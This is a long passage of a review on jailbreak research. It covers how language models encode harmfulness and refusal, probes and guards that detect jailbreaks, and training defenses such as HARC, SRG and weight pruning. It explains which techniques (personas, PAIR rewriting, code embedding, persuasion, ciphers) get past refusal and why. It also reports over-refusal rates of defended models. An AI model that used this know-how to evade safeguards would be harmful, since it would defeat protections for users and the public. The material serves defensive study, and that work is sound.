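*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its reply. The last token of the instruction is the first place where the model has processed the whole request, and the last fixed token comes just before the answer.

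They compared four groups of prompts at both places:

1. They found the typical activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted.
2. They took the model's mistakes, meaning harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused.
3. They checked which of the two typical groups each mistake resembled more.

When a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful or harmless requests, respectively. At the end of the whole prompt, they resembled those for prompts that had received the same response. The activations therefore seem to group by harmfulness first and by refusal a few tokens later.

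The first comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) explains that Zhao and colleagues removed the fixed tokens when labeling which requests the model accepted. Repeating this with Llama 3 8B raised the number of "accepted" harmful requests from 39 to 226, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%. The model mostly produced incoherent text, which counted as acceptance because it contained no refusal.

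Mishra and colleagues therefore kept the fixed tokens and tested the idea differently, on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took prompts that model A refused and model B answered, or the reverse. If a score measures only the harm in a prompt, A's score should be no better at predicting A's refusals than B's score is. Their statistic is

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

where π(A) is the chance that A's score ranks a prompt A refused above one it answered, and π(B) is the same for B. If the two models give identical scores and π(A) is 0.7, π(B) must be 0.3, because the models made opposite decisions, and Π is 0. A score based on the model's own probability of starting with a refusal had a Π of about 0.45.

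For the score that Zhao and colleagues use, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. This is good evidence that the end of the prompt reflects a model's own decision much more than the end of the instruction does.

One harmless prompt asks for synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but the score flagged it at the end of the instruction, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and the score flagged it only at the end of the prompt, where it matched the mistaken refusal.

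### The reply-inversion test

Grouping shows only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations. They calculated a harmfulness direction by the same subtraction used for the refusal direction, but with activations from the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, the two directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a task where their effects would differ.

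They appended a question asking whether the user's request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word of agreement now meant that the request was harmful. Their presentation of the work gives these examples:

| Request | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" |
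| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" |

The cake row is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusal words. With the direction added, the model's answer was that making a cake could cause harm. If the direction only produced refusal words, adding it would have made "No" more likely.

The last column is harder to interpret. When the refusal direction was added to the bomb request, the model answered "No", meaning the request was harmless. A stronger refusal signal shouldn't make a bomb seem safe, so the direction was probably just making the word "No" more likely. If so, the "No" for the cake doesn't prove that the direction left the judgment of harm unchanged, since the model would have answered "No" either way.

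### Latent Guard

If the harmfulness signal survives a jailbreak, it should make a cheap detector. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which scores a prompt by averaging this difference over the model's layers:

cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)

Here h is the activation at the end of the instruction, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. Latent Guard flags a prompt as harmful if the score is zero or more. For example, if the average similarities are 0.62 to the harmful examples and 0.58 to the harmless ones, the score is 0.04, so Latent Guard flags the prompt.

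Researchers measured the refusal and harmfulness signals on prompts that had jailbroken a model through suffixes found by search, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was generally low for jailbreaks, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. With Qwen2, Latent Guard, which uses the harmfulness signal to classify prompts, identified 75% of the persuasion prompts as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions.

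Part of the gap on persuasion comes from Llama Guard 3's threshold. Mishra and colleagues found that it flagged only 11% of the persuasion prompts whose plain versions it flagged. But its scores still separated persuasion prompts from harmless ones fairly well, and better than Latent Guard's did, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

A fair comparison has to give both detectors the same number of false alarms. Mishra and colleagues did this with 1,712 harmful prompts that used rewording, persuasion or jailbreak techniques, and 536 harmless prompts that contained alarming words or used jailbreak techniques. They set each detector to flag as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%:

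| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 23% |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 24% |
| Probe trained on 4,000 examples | 32% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard's score, taken at the end of the prompt | 44% |

These are medians over the 15 models. Counting the model's refusals would have caught more harmful prompts than using Latent Guard. The word-counting classifier had far more training data, but giving Latent Guard the same 4,000 examples raised its rate to only 24%.

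The score at the end of the prompt caught the most, but it mainly measures how close the model is to refusing, so it can do little about a request the model is fully willing to answer. Many of the extra prompts it caught also seem to have drawn hedged replies, sanitized replies or refusals in unusual words, which the search for stock phrases had counted as answers. In a separate sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

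Latent Guard was most consistently weak on persuasion, the technique on which it had originally looked strongest. In one example, a user asked about fabricating invoices and presented the question as fraud prevention. Gemma 3 12B answered, and neither Latent Guard nor Llama Guard 3 flagged the prompt. The probe trained on 4,000 examples held up under persuasion, and did better than a classifier trained on a summary of the same text. The activations therefore still contain some information about harm, but finding it takes more labeled data than Latent Guard uses.

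Probes that read a single token may also respond to the token itself. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the instruction's last token explained the harmfulness direction's readings in 71 of 75 runs. If harmful training examples tend to end differently from harmless ones, a probe that appears to detect harm may partly be detecting the ending.

### Personas, rewriting and code

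Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three kinds of jailbreak. DAN is a persona prompt, PAIR rewrites the request in plausible prose, and CodeAttack puts it inside computer code. They also measured the signals during the first 32 tokens of the answer, using new directions calculated from harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. For successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern was:

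| Attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

DAN seems to suppress refusal without hiding the harm, while CodeAttack looks much like a harmless prompt on both the harm and refusal signals. The result for PAIR is odd, because its high refusal signal should have produced a refusal. Chua and colleagues measured these signals near the end of the network, where they may not reflect what decides the reply. PAIR's pattern also differs on Qwen2.5 7B, where PAIR and DAN both had moderate to high values for both signals, although CodeAttack again looked harmless.

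The researchers conclude that a model recognizes harm while producing it, even if it missed the harm in the prompt. This is plausible, but they calculated the harmfulness direction for answers by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, which differ in subject as well as harm. A safety lesson about explosives might therefore also score highly.

There is better-controlled evidence for role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They put both into four role-play prompts and tested three families of models. If r is the difference in activations between the plain harmful and harmless requests, and δ is the same difference inside the role-play, the share of the original difference that survives is

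ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

In an invented example, r = (2, 0) and δ = (1.8, 0.5), so ρ = 3.6/4 = 0.9, which means 90% of the original difference remains.

In successful role-plays, the difference stayed strong at the words of the request but weakened at the fixed tokens before the answer. It was weaker at those tokens than in role-plays the model refused. Reversing some of these changes in the activations restored refusal, so the changes were at least part of why the role-plays worked.

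The strong signal at the request is partly to be expected. These models process text from left to right, so an instruction that comes after the request can't change the activations at the request itself. The harmful and harmless requests also contain different words, which alone would produce some difference in the activations. The measurement shows that information about harm remains in the activations during the role-play, but it doesn't show that the model treats the request as a real request for harmful help.

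Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of jailbreak on four older models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models, although a larger drop didn't clearly go with a higher success rate. The results may differ because Ball and colleagues measured the signal at a marker that ends the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that activations after the instruction reflect refusal more than harm. Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated their analysis with activations averaged over the whole prompt.

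They also found evidence that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. They calculated the average shift in activations caused by one type and subtracted it while the model processed successful jailbreaks of all types. Whichever type's shift they subtracted, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average. Subtracting a random shift of the same size left between 57% and 71% working. However, the shared mechanism could act on the model's representation of harm, on refusal or on both.

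*JailbreakLens* (2024), which studied models from the same period, reports differences between techniques. Some story-based prompts looked safe to a model. In one example with a suffix found by search, the model still gave refusal words a high probability. The suffix had made words of agreement slightly more likely but had not fully hidden the harm.

### Training harm and refusal together

There is only weak evidence that strengthening the harmfulness signal can restore refusal when a persona prompt has left that signal high. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that once a model's refusal mechanism is disabled, even greatly strengthening the signal doesn't bring back refusal. In small models, Kwon found that strengthening it restored refusal only partly, and the effect wasn't specific to harmful requests.

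Chua and colleagues instead retrain the model so that harmful requests produce both signals. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between an activation and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the same for refusal. For a harmful prompt, their method HARC adds this penalty:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

With the margin m set at 0.5, a persona prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = −0.1 has a penalty of 0 for harmfulness and 0.6 for refusal. The harmfulness signal is already above the margin, so training has to raise the refusal signal. Harmless prompts are instead penalized for any positive value of either signal. HARC applies the same rules to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Other loss terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

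Chua and colleagues call this "coupling", although the formula scores the two signals separately and has no term linking them. But after training, the two directions were more closely aligned in the layers that HARC targeted.

The next table gives attack success rates and over-refusal on XSTest. Ordinary refusal training used the same data as HARC.

| Model and training | PAIR | Persuasion | Nested stories | CodeAttack | XSTest safe questions refused |
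|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

HARC made three of the four attacks much less successful, but ordinary refusal training did about as well on PAIR. HARC's clearest advantage is that it didn't increase over-refusal on XSTest. Some of that advantage may come from its term that preserves harmless answers rather than from the two signals, since ordinary refusal training had no such term.

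CodeAttack is the exception, as the two-signal account predicts. HARC has little to strengthen when neither signal is present in the prompt, and it reduced CodeAttack's success rate by only six to eight percentage points on these models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the rate fell much further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, while the rates for the other three attacks fell below 1%. Without HARC, the large model was more vulnerable to CodeAttack than the small one, probably because it was better at following the code.

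Training on the prompt alone or the answer alone reduced average attack success about as much as training on both. The harm signal in the answer therefore matters less to HARC's robustness than the method's motivation suggests, though training on both led to the least over-refusal. Chua and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew how HARC worked. Someone with access to the model's weights could undo it by training on about 160 harmful examples.

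### Which techniques hide the goal

Role-play and personas best fit the second explanation, in which the model still recognizes the harm but fails to refuse. Gibberish suffixes found by automated search probably do too, because restoring a single direction in the model's activations makes it refuse again, and the words of the request are still in the prompt. With these techniques, a probe for harm has a signal to detect, although Latent Guard's results show that a few hundred examples aren't enough to detect it reliably.

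Persuasion and plausible rewriting both weaken the harmfulness signal and make refusal less likely. PAIR can make a request look less harmful than an ordinary harmless one. A rewritten request may also really be less harmful than the original, in which case a lower signal is correct. A detector for these techniques needs either examples of disguised harmful and harmless requests or access to the answer as well as the request.

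Requests hidden in code fit the first explanation, that the technique hides the goal from the model. Ciphers and Base64 probably do too, but these studies provide almost no direct evidence about them. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Zhao and colleagues' three classes of jailbreak contain no encodings. A model may do much of the decoding as it writes its answer. If so, a probe that reads only the prompt would run too early to detect the goal, and a developer would need to decode the prompt first or monitor the answer.

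All of these measurements come from open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't read the activations of Claude, GPT or Gemini. A more capable model might decode a cipher before it starts its answer, which would make the harm visible to a probe on the prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could check this by comparing the harmfulness signal for the same requests in plain text and in Base64, both at the end of the prompt and during the answer.

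## Does protection carry over to techniques not seen in training?

Developers train defenses on the jailbreaks they know about, but attackers can use others. Researchers test whether protection carries over by leaving a technique out of training and then using it against the finished defense.

A test on unseen techniques is hard to interpret without knowing whether the goals were new too. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was held out of training in turn, the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the held-out attacks and flagged no harmless prompts. But every attack had the same goal, so the detector could have recognized the goal and ignored the technique. Other tests combine familiar techniques with new goals. Andriushchenko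 and Flammarion did this when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests, as did Farzam and colleagues when they held out categories of harm.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

The most direct evidence that protection might not carry over comes from *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), in which Kirch, Weisser and colleagues applied 35 techniques to the same 300 harmful requests. Their total of 10,800 prompts suggests that they also included the plain version of each request. They gave the prompts to five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a grading model decided which answers were harmful.

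They then trained probes, some linear and others small neural networks, to predict whether a prompt would succeed from the activations at its last token. Half the prompts in the data had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On new prompts that used known techniques, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for two Llama models and a Mistral model, and at least 70% for Qwen2.5 and Gemma.

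For the held-out test, the researchers trained probes on nine of the ten most successful techniques, tested them on the tenth, and repeated this for each technique. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, individual probes often did worse than guessing, and only a few passed 80%. The probes did consistently better on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. Every technique used the same 300 requests, so the drop in accuracy comes from the change of technique rather than new goals.

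The high accuracy on known techniques may make the probe look slightly better than it is. On the Mistral model, one persona prompt succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the median technique succeeded 26% of the time. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing that persona and predicting success whenever it appeared, but this would not help with a technique not seen in training.

Predicting success is also a different task from blocking harmful requests. All 10,800 prompts ask for something harmful, so a perfect harm detector would flag them all and could not predict which ones succeed. The result is good evidence that techniques get past refusal in different ways, but much weaker evidence that a probe for harmful goals would fail on a new technique. Kirch and colleagues also say that jailbreaks may share some feature that their probes were too simple to find.

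### Changing what the model does

Ball and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. As described earlier, they subtracted one jailbreak type's average shift in activations while the model read other types, and few of the jailbreaks still worked. They calculated each shift by comparing disguised and plain versions of the same request:

d(t) = average over goals of [h(t, g) − h(g)]

Let h(t, g) be the activation for goal g in technique t, and h(g) the activation for the plain request. Subtracting h(g) from h(t, g) cancels most of the information about the goal, so it probably matters little whether the goals in the test are new.

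The two findings are compatible because a probe has to predict whether a jailbreak succeeds, while subtracting a shift only has to change the model's behavior. Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, and it refuses a harmful request whenever the first coordinate is above −2. A plain harmful request sits at (0, 0). Technique A moves it to (−3s, 4s) and technique B moves it to (−3s, −4s), where the strength s varies from prompt to prompt. Either technique succeeds once s reaches 2/3.

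A probe trained on A would measure how far a prompt lies along A's shift, (−3, 4). Its score for an A prompt is 9s + 16s = 25s, which rises with the strength of the technique. For a B prompt the score is 9s − 16s = −7s, which falls as B gets stronger, so the probe ranks B's failures above its successes and does worse than guessing. Subtracting A's shift at full strength from a successful B prompt at (−3, −4) still makes the model refuse, because the result is (0, −8) and its first number is above −2. A and B have the same effect on the first number, which determines refusal, but opposite effects on the second, and that difference is enough to make the probe's predictions wrong.

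Kirch and colleagues also steered their models, pushing activations toward what a probe associated with failed jailbreaks. The models then complied with harmful requests less often, and the best version of the steering did better than a short round of safety training on the same data. This shows that the probes had found something that affects behavior. But the 100 test requests didn't use any jailbreak technique, so the experiment didn't test whether the protection would carry over to a new one.

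A developer who uses steering also needs a detector to decide which prompts to steer, or else has to steer every prompt and accept the effect on harmless ones.

### Retraining a guard from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the assumption that some techniques will always get through. Their proposal is to watch for successful jailbreaks and update the guard as soon as one appears:

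1. The developer collects at least one successful prompt for each new technique.
2. A language model summarizes the technique and applies it to other harmful requests, with up to 1,000 attempts per technique.
3. The developer trains the guard on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.
4. The developer adjusts the guard's threshold so that the system refuses about as often as it did before.

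They tested this with Llama Guard 2 in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six techniques. With one training example of each technique, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same techniques and by 93.6% on what the paper calls unseen variants. The training set and the two test sets used different requests, so the individual goals were new, but all the requests came from AdvBench.

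"Unseen" did not reach very far:

| Technique in the training examples | Change in the unseen variant |
|---|---|
| Automatic rewriting (PAIR) | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| Request nested in a table or a program | Nested in a paragraph instead |
| Asking for a warning in place of a refusal | Also dictates how the reply begins |
| Many examples of a compliant model | More examples |
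| Gradual escalation over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Caesar cipher or character codes | Morse code |

Some of these changes were not new to the guard. The technique that nests requests in a table or program also uses translation, misspellings and random characters, so the guard's training may have covered both halves of the PAIR variant separately. Replacing a Caesar cipher with Morse code is a bigger change, but the guard had already learned to treat encoded text as suspicious. The benchmark never holds out a whole technique. A harder test would train the guard on five of the six techniques and attack it with the sixth.

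Within those limits the method works well, and much of its success comes from the generated prompts. Averaged over seen techniques and variants, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard was trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of generated ones. Filters that search for character patterns also did well on the seen techniques, but lost more of their advantage on the variants.

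After retraining, the guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries. Its harmless training prompts came from the same collection, which Peng and colleagues say may partly explain the result. They did not separately test harmless prompts that use a jailbreak technique, such as a novelist's role-play. The approach also depends on noticing the first successful jailbreaks, and that may be too late if one answer can do serious damage.

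### Reasoning about plain requests

A developer could instead try to train for techniques that nobody has observed yet. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), which uses no jailbreaks in its training data.

GPT-4o first writes out its reasoning about each plain harmful request. Its guidelines are to work step by step, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the score. Other models discard any example that ignores the guidelines or fails to refuse. The model being trained then learns to produce this reasoning without seeing the guidelines.

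The table compares SRG with ordinary refusal training on the same 5,000 harmful requests, for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Training included none of the five techniques below the first row. "Self-cipher" is a role-play about secret codes that uses ordinary language.

| Attack | 8B, refusal training | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusal training | 70B, SRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
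| Handwritten role-play | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self-cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

The plain test requests came from different datasets than the training requests, so the individual goals were also new, although many of the kinds of harm had probably appeared in training.

SRG protects against unseen techniques much better than refusal training does, but very unevenly. It nearly eliminates failures on the two role-play techniques but still fails on more than half of the PAIR prompts. Adding more of the same data doesn't fix ordinary refusal training. Increasing the harmful requests in training from 800 to 5,000 lowered the 8B model's failure rate from 66% to 50% on past-tense prompts but raised it from 31.5% to 45.5% on role-play.

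Reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only to reason step by step failed on 30% of role-plays, about the same rate as with refusal training. Adding reflection and safety scores reduced this to 11%. In one example, the model gave its draft a safety score of 0.0 and then answered anyway. Requiring the final answer to follow from the score reduced failures to 4.5%.

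The researchers think refusal-trained models can already refuse unfamiliar jailbreaks but don't do so reliably. As evidence, they sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and in effect counted an attack as stopped if any answer was safe. With 64 samples, the success rate of persuasion attacks against the refusal-trained 8B model fell from 92% to 32%. This measure is very generous, because a model that refuses a prompt only one time in ten will refuse at least once in 64 tries with probability 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or about 99.9%. A real attacker can also try 64 times and needs only one harmful answer.

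They also found that adding a guideline about roles before the prompt cut PAIR's success rate against SRG from 68% to 14% on the 8B model and from 58% to 4% on the 70B model. The same guideline barely reduced PAIR's success against the refusal-trained 8B model. Adding a guideline is a useful way to update a deployed model, but the researchers wrote this one after seeing which PAIR prompts had worked, so PAIR was no longer an unseen technique.

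SRG's effect on over-refusal is unclear. SRG did slightly better than refusal training on the reported tests of helpfulness, but those tests cover coding, math and tool use. They don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, such as writing a film scene about piracy.

### Training against an attacker that adapts

Several of the same researchers tried to generate the new techniques themselves. In Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, one model attacks and another defends. GPT-4o extracts strategies from ten papers on jailbreaks, and the attacker applies them to 4,000 harmful requests, analyzes its failed attempts and tries again. The defender is then trained to refuse the prompts that succeeded. The researchers ran two rounds of attack and training.

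The defender started as a model already hardened with representation rerouting, which disrupts the internal activations behind harmful answers. The table gives attack success rates before and after each round.

| Test | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six known techniques | 15.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| The attacker's latest prompts | 73% | 4% | 7% |
| Five techniques from outside | 20.75% | 19.45% | 7.85% |

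The middle row uses 100 goals that were absent from training, with eight tries per goal. The paper calls these attacks unseen, but they come from the same attacker that wrote the training data, so they mostly test new goals and new prompts in a familiar style. The attacker did change its approach, though. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of its successes against the starting model but under 5% after the first round, when neutral technical language and hypothetical questions worked best.

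The last row is the proper test of new techniques, and almost all of the improvement there is against one attack. The starting model already resisted the other four, none of which succeeded more than 3.75% of the time. The fifth, which adapts its prompt to the target, had a success rate of 100% at the start, 96% after the first round and 38% after the second.

Even that result depends on the grader. The 100% came from a rule-based check, but when a language model graded the same attack, it scored the starting model as already resisting most attempts. So the evidence that this training protects against techniques it didn't include comes from a single attack, and the two graders disagree about how often that attack worked on the starting model.

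How often the defender over-refuses is again unknown. The researchers sensibly included XSTest in the training data to limit this, but XSTest therefore can't serve as an independent test of the result.

### Simulating jailbreaks inside the model

*Steering Beyond the Support*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes training that needs neither jailbreak prompts nor a list of strategies. It creates artificial activations that resemble those of a jailbroken model and trains a defense on them. In the notation of Papernotes' *Steering Beyond the Support*, a summary of the paper, each simulated activation is

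h′ = h + R · v

where h is the activation for a plain harmful request that the model refuses, v is a direction that strongly changes what happens in later layers, and R sets the size of the push. Training alternates between two steps. One searches for directions that the current defense handles badly, and the other trains the defense to move the resulting activations back toward refusal while leaving harmless ones nearly unchanged.

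All six jailbreak families in the test were therefore new to the defense. The harmful training requests came from other datasets, with duplicates of the test requests removed, so the individual goals were new too. Average StrongREJECT scores fell from 14.9% to 4.0% for Llama 3 8B, from 59.7% to 5.3% for Mistral 7B and from 33.3% to 4.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. An earlier steering method that trains on real jailbreaks scored between 1.8% and 8.4% on the families used in its training, but over 30% on unseen ones.

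These are the best held-out results of the three training methods, though the models, attacks and graders differ. According to Papernotes, the defended models refused between 16% and 23% of harmless requests on a benchmark of borderline prompts. That is a lot, but a Mistral 7B model trained with representation rerouting, the starting point for the adaptive training above, refused 83%. Some of the defended models' training data came from the same benchmark, so they could refuse other harmless borderline requests more often.

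An attacker who knew how the defense worked raised the score on Mistral 7B to 15.5%. The method may also miss Base64 and ciphers, because adding a direction to the activation for a plain request might never produce an activation similar to that for encoded text. If so, simulated jailbreaks cover many techniques that nobody has written down yet, but not every kind.

### How new is too new

Protection carries over reliably to new prompts that use a known technique and fairly well to modifications of that technique, but unpredictably to different techniques. SRG stopped all the self-cipher prompts in its test but fewer than half of the PAIR prompts, though neither technique was in its training data. Absence from the training data therefore doesn't determine whether protection fails. The failures are concentrated in persuasion and plausible rewriting, which look most like ordinary conversation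 and also weaken the harmfulness signal inside models, so a well-written request with a believable reason may be more of a threat than a strange new persona.

The same guard can look strong or weak depending on which technique a tester uses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an automated genetic search got past a guard in 3% of attempts, while attacks written by a language model got past it in 19%. Both used the same goals, and the language model typically had only 24 candidate prompts per goal, compared with 720 for the genetic search. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews larger comparisons, which have found no defense that is best against every attack.

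*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that a model that mostly resisted existing techniques individually was less able to resist them in combination. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that most apparently new jailbreaks recombine familiar skills. They build a dictionary of these skills from known attacks, use it to reconstruct unseen ones, and train models on varied combinations of the skills. They report that this training carries over strongly to unseen jailbreaks.

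If they are right, a technique is new to the extent that the dictionary can't reconstruct it. This measure would be convenient, but it depends on how general the entries are. Almost any future persuasion attack is a repeat if the dictionary has an entry as broad as "make the request look legitimate", but almost every attack is new if each kind of excuse has its own entry. Taxonomies have the same problem because they can also divide techniques finely or coarsely.

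Distance between activations avoids the need for labels. *Steering Beyond the Support* uses a measure of this kind, the share of a simulated activation h that lies within the space occupied by a real family of jailbreaks:

coverage = ‖P h‖² / ‖h‖²

P keeps only the part of h inside that space. If h = (3, 4) and the real jailbreaks vary only along the first axis, the coverage is 9/25, or 36%. Coverage of all six families rose during training as attack success fell, so the measure seems to track protection. But developers have to calculate it separately for each model, and they need examples of the real technique, which they don't have for attacks not yet invented.

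Distance can also be a poor predictor of protection. In the two-dimensional example, A and B point in quite different directions, but a defense built from A still stops B. A measure of newness would have to count only the differences that affect whether a particular defense works. At present, the only way to find those differences is to attack the defense and see whether it fails.

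## Does protection carry over to goals not seen in training?

Developers can't list every harmful goal or technique in advance, so a model trained to refuse requests for malware and weapons may later get a request for a harm its training data never mentioned. Researchers test whether a defense covers such requests by leaving a whole category of harm out of the data they use to build it. Leaving out only individual requests makes the test much easier to pass, because a new request for malware looks a lot like the old ones.

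### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the parts of a model that produce a harmful answer once refusal has failed. They did this by pruning, which means setting some of the model's weights (the billions of numbers it learns in training) to zero and checking what the model can no longer do:

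1. They collected harmful answers to 412 requests from AdvBench, using a version of the model with its refusals disabled.
2. They scored every weight by how much it supported those answers.
3. They scored every weight again by how much it mattered for 412 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.
4. They pruned the weights with the highest scores for harmful answers, but spared any that also scored high for ordinary ones.

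The score for a weight W in the second step is

I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

where L = −log p(answer | request), averaged over the examples. L is low when the model finds the harmful answer likely. Setting W to zero changes L by about −I(W), so a negative score means that the weight supports harmful answers. If W = 0.5 and ∂L/∂W = −0.2, for example, the score is −0.1, and removing the weight raises L by about 0.1.

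Pruning 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, made harmful answers much rarer. Removing so few weights can have this effect because it only has to break something that harmful answers depend on. The pruned weights are only part of the mechanism, and a model with just those weights would not produce anything useful.

Which weights are pruned matters more than how many. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect, and pruning the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harm less. The method doesn't isolate every ability this cleanly. When the researchers pruned the weights that mattered most for trivia questions, harmful answers got worse roughly in step with factual accuracy.

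The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test they supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, which makes refusal difficult, and pruning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.55 to 0.04. A harder test also disabled the model's refusals. On AdvBench requests kept out of the pruning data, pruning reduced harm by 82% to 97%, depending on how much factual accuracy the researchers were willing to lose. On HEx-PHI, a different set of requests, the score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruning settings may have differed between the two datasets, but the effect seems to have weakened on new data even though no category of request was held out.

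### Pruning with one category and testing on another

To test new goals, Orgad and colleagues chose weights using one category of AdvBench requests and measured harm on a different category from HEx-PHI. Many requests belong to two categories. A request for malware that steals personal data, for instance, also involves a privacy violation, so if it were used to choose the weights, privacy would not be an entirely new goal in the test.

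To prevent this, the researchers had a language model label each AdvBench request with every category that applied. For pruning, they kept only requests in the first category and not the second, then checked by hand that none from the second remained. They also removed first-category requests from the test set. They ran a test only if at least 50 pruning examples were left, because pruning with fewer often damaged the model.

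Harm fell substantially for almost every pair of categories. Weights chosen from malware answers, for example, also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. The models' refusals were disabled during these tests, so more frequent refusals can't explain the drop. The sets of weights chosen from different harms overlapped substantially with each other but had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia.

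This is the best evidence that different harmful goals have something in common inside a model, which a defense could target. The connection also has a downside. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) report in *Behind Harmful Compliance* that removing a model's safeguards for one category of harm also weakens them for others.

However, the held-out categories were unseen only during pruning. Meta and Alibaba had presumably already trained these models to refuse requests for malware, hate speech and the rest. The shared weights might therefore support answers to any kind of request the model has learned to refuse, while answers about a harm that refusal training never covered might not depend on them.

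### What pruning costs, and what it leaves

The side effects fit that interpretation. Refusal training covers some financial requests, such as insider trading, so Orgad and colleagues asked the pruned models for legitimate financial advice. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The two Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions but opened with an apology 46% and 73% of the time. Most of this damage did not show up in general benchmarks, although instruction-following scores did fall.

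Pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, but only with some help. Llama and Qwen2.5 14B refused at least 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful. When the researchers supplied the first words of the explanation, another model rated Llama's explanations 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning, and Qwen's 3.9, down from 5.0. Llama also still called every harmful request harmful, but it called 32% of harmless requests harmful too, up from 2%.

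The models also kept much of their harmful knowledge. A short round of training on harmful examples largely restored harmful answers, though some of these answers had the right format but little usable content.

### Where the separation comes from

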